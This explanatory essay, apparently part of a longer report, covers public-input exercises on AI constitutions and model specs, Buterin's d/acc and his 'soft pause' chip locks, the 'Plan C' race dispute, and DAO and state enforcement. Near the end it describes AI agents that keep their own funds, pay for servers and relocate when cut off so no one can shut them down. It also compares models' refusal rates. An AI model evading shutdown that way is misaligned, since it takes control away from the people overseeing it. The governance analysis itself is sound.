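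Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers supplied 21 example statements to start, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained. For example, they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it also shows that a company can settle a moral question before anyone votes by judging what is feasible.

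Polis divided participants into two opinion groups, with about 65% in the larger. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which required about 85% support in each group if support was equal in both.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule. This is only partly fair, because even if one group was unanimous, a statement needed more than 72% support in the other. But the objection does hold for minorities that the software did not detect.

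A more basic problem is that few people judged each statement. Participants cast an average of 38 votes each, so the 275 surviving statements averaged at most about 139 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. At 85% support, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so some statements near the cutoff must have passed or failed by chance.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what to avoid.

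### How the two models differed

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. During training, a model writes pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Everything except the constitution was the same for both models, including the data, the settings and the random seed.

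| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's constitution did not make the model less capable. The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. The public model used stereotypes less often in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement on disability.

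Elo ratings come from people who compare two models' answers. A 22-point lead means raters preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant. They label the row "harmfulness" in their table but treat it as harmlessness in their text, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model refused more often on opinion-poll questions about politics, and its answers matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. People had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted a model that was less willing to express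 the public's opinions.

The experiment compared two lists of principles, so it cannot show that the public writes better principles than a company does. Anthropic's staff might have seen the same improvement if they had added a line about disability themselves. Because only one model was trained per constitution, the experiment also cannot show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The raters came from a separate platform, so their preferences do not show whether the 1,002 participants got the model they had asked for.

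No one measured how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing such constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated this for individual principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge one that matters more for setting rules, which is that they included each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts among them. Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be honest and kind, but the participants never voted on the difficult decisions, such as what it should do when an honest answer would be unkind.

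Anthropic made modest use of the results, adding one principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in March 2024.

By January 2026 Anthropic had replaced its list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. It sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but its announcement mentions no public survey or vote. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, and Willison (2026) counted fifteen by name, including two Catholic clergymen. Anthropic says it hopes an outside community will come to critique such documents.

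The new format would make the 2023 method hard to repeat, because nobody can assemble a long, connected argument from the winning statements in a Polis vote. But it contains clearer choices to put to the public. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to put safety, in the sense of not undermining human oversight, ahead of its other ethical values when they conflict. A citizens' assembly could debate that order, with experts on both sides.

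### OpenAI's public-input exercises

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Early the next year, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. It also published the first Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and invited the public to comment for two weeks.

A larger exercise followed in 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own languages. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

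Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The rankings matched closely on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the differences were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have agreed with participants' because of that training rather than the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help to test this.

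OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views. In the first, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, which an AI model checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed subtler preferences, such as how people wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method would be slow with many more participants.

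OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also said that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so public input had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

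OpenAI said in February 2025 that it wanted much broader public input in future, and in March 2026 that it was investing in mechanisms such as collective alignment. The next major revision came that October, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), describes no role for the public beyond a general promise to learn from feedback, alongside research and real-world use. Earlier survey results may still have influenced the text.

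The revision gave outsiders no formal authority. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, and developers and users can direct the model only within them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed commentary on the changes, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the chain of command was fundamentally the same and that the Spec was still the only source of top-level instructions.

### Is public input only advisory?

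The main objection to these exercises is that the company chooses the question and may disregard the answer. Both are true of Anthropic and OpenAI, though Anthropic gave participants more control over the agenda. Its participants could submit their own statements, and they wrote most of those that passed moderation. OpenAI's participants could explain their views at length, but only about prompts the company had selected.

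Both companies asked the public how a model should talk to its users, but not whether to train a more powerful model, which dangers should stop its release, or how much to spend on safety. Those are the decisions that people who distrust AI companies most want to influence. Huang and colleagues say that their method does not cover a company's organisational and governance decisions, and they worry that it could draw attention away from those decisions.

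A company may have good reasons to reject some of the public's answers. OpenAI's participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might approve a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if someone sent millions of them. They could also approve erotica without weighing the risk to children. A thousand survey respondents have no mandate to bind everyone else who uses a model. If their votes were final, whoever recruited them and wrote the prompts would have a great deal of power.

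But a company could address participants' lack of information by giving them the missing facts and asking again. OpenAI itself says people need more context and more time to deliberate. An independent body could choose the participants and the questions. The company could promise in advance either to adopt any proposal with enough support across groups or to publish its reasons for refusing and let participants reply.

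OpenAI has released its data and discussed changes that it did not adopt, and Anthropic's partners released the votes and their method. Outsiders can use these records to criticise a company's choices, which they could not do if the company had consulted only its own staff. A company that ignores the criticism loses some credibility but still controls the model.

Public input has changed some of the rules for AI models, but the changes have mostly been minor and made with the company's consent. A company could go further by promising to follow the public's decisions, but it could withdraw that promise when following them became burdensome. Platforms in Taiwan, by contrast, cannot choose whether to verify their advertisers.

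## Could decentralized mechanisms restrain frontier AI without states?

Token votes and public consultations are meant to steer the companies that build AI. Vitalik Buterin's main proposal is to make the rest of the world harder to harm, so that less depends on how those companies behave. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

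### Why Buterin favours defence

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade does great harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, because the pursuit of profit produces too little of some technologies, including those that protect people from other technologies. He also polled people on three social platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to have. They overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly held by any of the candidates he named. Polls like this are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but the fear of monopoly recurs in all his later essays.

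Buterin (2025) gives the fullest statement of the programme in *d/acc*. He wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering that slows epidemics, vaccines that anyone can inspect, and software with mathematically proven security. He thinks defence and decentralization support each other because small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy. If attack is easy, people live under constant threat until somebody offers protection and then stays in charge.

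He distrusts central control even when it is meant for safety, because whoever holds it can cause the disaster. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military.

This defence needs funding, and open technology is often hard to sell. Buterin acknowledges a common complaint that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which visible apps win money and the obscure software they depend on gets none. His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. The questions are narrow because people answer broad ones badly. In one well-known study, people offered to pay about $80 to save birds, whether it was 2,000 birds or 200,000. Each juror answers a small random sample of the questions, competing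 AI models estimate the rest, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine the final shares. The scheme might divide a safety budget well, but it doesn't raise the money or restrain a developer who doesn't need a grant.

### Liability and the soft pause

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that defensive technology might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, someone would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin responded with two proposals.

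The first is legal liability, under which people harmed by an AI system could sue those responsible. Buterin prefers this to detailed rules, which go out of date. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

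He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. Since many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also hold developers liable, along with the companies that offer AI as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a disaster. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines.

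Liability depends entirely on courts, and it works poorly for the largest harms. It fails completely if a disaster kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. It also gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters whose damages they couldn't pay. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society. But the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so the precaution is worth only $1 billion to its owners, and they won't pay for it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only a state can impose it.

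Buterin's second proposal, for use if liability is too weak, is a "soft pause": the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. In his most developed version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Any one of them could start a pause by refusing to sign. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could keep one company's machines running while stopping another's. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

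The design addresses two of Buterin's worries about regulation. It doesn't rely on the cost of training, and once the locks are in place, a government would find it hard to exempt its own military. It also treats countries equally. He contrasts it with a proposal by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States first wins a decisive lead and then in effect forces China to accept limits.

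But chip makers would have to add the locks, and they have little reason to unless the law requires it. Governments would have to agree on the three bodies, inspect data centres and stop the sale of chips without locks. A blockchain would play only a small part, which Buterin suggests could be publishing the signatures so that everyone sees the same ones.

The locks would also take time to spread. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has a lock from today, and nobody retires old chips. Half of all computing power would be locked after one year, and three quarters after two. Reaching 90% would take about three years and four months, and reaching 99% would take more than six and a half years. This might be too late on the short timelines that prompted the proposal, unless governments also found the older chips and shut them down.

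Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. A pause would therefore give defence time to catch up.

### Does defence win?

Some technologies help attackers more than defenders, at least at first. Cryptography is an awkward example for Buterin because d/acc relies on it for secure software, private credentials and blockchains. In early December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies warned that AI discoveries affect some current cryptography, though officials saw no immediate widespread threat. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

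Defenders have replacements and a warning, as Buterin would hope, but they have to upgrade every system, because an attacker needs only one that somebody has missed. Blockchains are particularly hard to upgrade because no one can order their users to move their money to safer accounts. The soft pause would also need secure signatures, since anyone who could forge them could keep the chips running.

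The two camps disagree more sharply about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Buterin sympathises with the companies that release them, many of which are Chinese. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools. His critics reply that a release cannot be undone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Neither a token vote nor a court can retrieve every copy of a model that turns out to be good at designing weapons.

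Buterin has also suggested a middle course. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation held them all. This would be easier to reverse than an open release, but the company that trained the model would have to hand over the weights.

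### The dispute over "Plan C"

In autumn 2026, Buterin fell out over this problem with Scott Alexander, a blogger and leading figure among the rationalists, a community of writers many of whom have long worried about AI. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It holds that AI companies worried about safety must stop even if their rivals carry on, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others do not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

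Alexander's first choice, "Plan A", is for everyone, including governments, to agree to pause together. But he thinks this will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in "Plan C", what to do without a global pause. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about safety need to lead and to employ people who share that concern. If those people leave, he argues, less careful companies will take the lead.

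Decker (2026) supports him with an economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Safety takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker, whose post was sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

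Under Plan C, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, then pause among themselves just before AI becomes extremely dangerous. They then work on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both cases people who are sure of their own goodness build the dangerous AI first.

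Buterin uses one of Alexander's own ideas against him. Alexander once praised "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Buterin thinks that racing, like violence, works equally well for anyone, because a company with bad values can race just as fast and give the same excuse. EconoTimes reports him arguing that if several companies adopt Plan C, each may come to see the others as the threat it has to beat. He claims only medium confidence in his essay.

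Alexander replied that he too prefers bargains that benefit everyone, and that his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. When bargaining fails, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

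Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and thinks the comparisons leave out the danger that the "good" side creates. He imagines a drug cartel in Mexico preparing to overthrow the government, and a militia planning to seize power first, arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. A government that defeated the cartel would not reward the militia. Much of the dispute depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Pace's comparison is better if building it is likely to kill everyone, whoever builds it, while Alexander's Ukraine comparison is closer if a careful company has a good chance of making it safe.

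Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander about people who quit and raise the alarm. He argues that they help, and that a reasonable amount of this probably improves the odds even under Plan C. But he accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may never happen and people should prepare for that. He is also much warier than Buterin of spreading powerful AI widely. In *AI #197*, he says some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

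Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which one company stops trying to make its models more capable, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes capability work if nobody follows. The company would lose a few months' lead but avoid the permanent surrender that Alexander fears. Irving also explains that a promise to pause only if others do can be harder to obtain than a simple pause, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies are bad at doing.

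All of these plans rely on people inside the companies to restrain themselves. A worried employee can resign, but the company can hire a replacement.

### Could a DAO stop a training run?

Suppose a DAO with a million members and a $200 million treasury learns that a company is about to train a dangerously capable model. Members holding 90 percent of the tokens vote to stop the training. The company has its own data centres and has never agreed to obey the DAO, so the vote does not bind it.

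The DAO's smart contracts can carry out the vote by refusing the company grants and tokens. They can also deny the company any computing power the DAO controls, but this would hardly affect it, because decentralized training runs have used only a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier model needs. Members could organise a boycott or spend the treasury on publicity. These measures put pressure on the company, but it can still finish the training run.

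The DAO would be in a stronger position if the company had agreed to terms beforehand. Suppose three rival companies each put $100 million into a smart contract and forfeit it if they train a model above a certain size. A blockchain is useful here because the rivals don't need to trust one another to hold the money. But the contract can't detect what happens inside a data centre, so somebody has to inspect the site and report what they find. And if a company expects to earn $1 billion by finishing first, it will give up the $100 million and carry on, so the others would need a court to enforce the agreement.

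A DAO could hold one of the three keys in Buterin's soft pause. Its vote would physically stop the chips, because chip makers would already have built in the lock, as the law required. But voting power in most large DAOs is concentrated, so a few rich token holders might be able to shut down the world's data centres.

A 2026 survey edited by the computer scientists Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels reports that decentralized systems lack mainstream adoption and are a poor match for an AI industry run by centralized companies. It also raises the danger of AI agents that nobody has the authority to shut down. An agent could keep money in its own blockchain account, pay for servers and move elsewhere when a provider cut it off. The same feature that prevents a company from interfering with a smart contract would then prevent anyone from interfering with the agent. A DAO could hold an off switch, but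 only if the agent's designers had included one.

Scholars of AI governance have focused on computing power for this reason. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that large data centres are easy to detect, that chips can be counted and withheld, and that very few companies make the most advanced ones. This bottleneck makes frontier AI easier to regulate, but also easier to monopolise. Sastry, Heim and colleagues warn that controls on computing power could invade privacy and concentrate power, which is also Buterin's worry.

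Enforcement also raises the question of who has the right to order it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguish between widening access to AI, widening participation in building it, sharing its profits and sharing decisions about it. These goals can conflict. A company that releases open weights widens access, but it also makes an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. A DAO that could stop a training run would have a similar problem, since most of the people affected hold no tokens. Elected governments have a better claim to decide for their own citizens, but foreigners affected by American AI cannot vote in American elections.

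### Would a state have stopped it?

A state could stop the company in the example, though it might choose not to. Its legislature could ban the training run, a court could order the company to obey, and officials could freeze the company's accounts or cut off its electricity.

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that missed the December deadline would not be breaking the law. The Accord resembles the DAO's vote in this respect, but the government, unlike the DAO, could follow it with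 legislation.

The European Union has gone further. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

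Even so, the Commission might not be able to stop the training run. Its powers mainly concern models offered in the EU, so they might not cover an American company that trained a model in the US and used it only internally. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the kind of exemption Buterin predicted.
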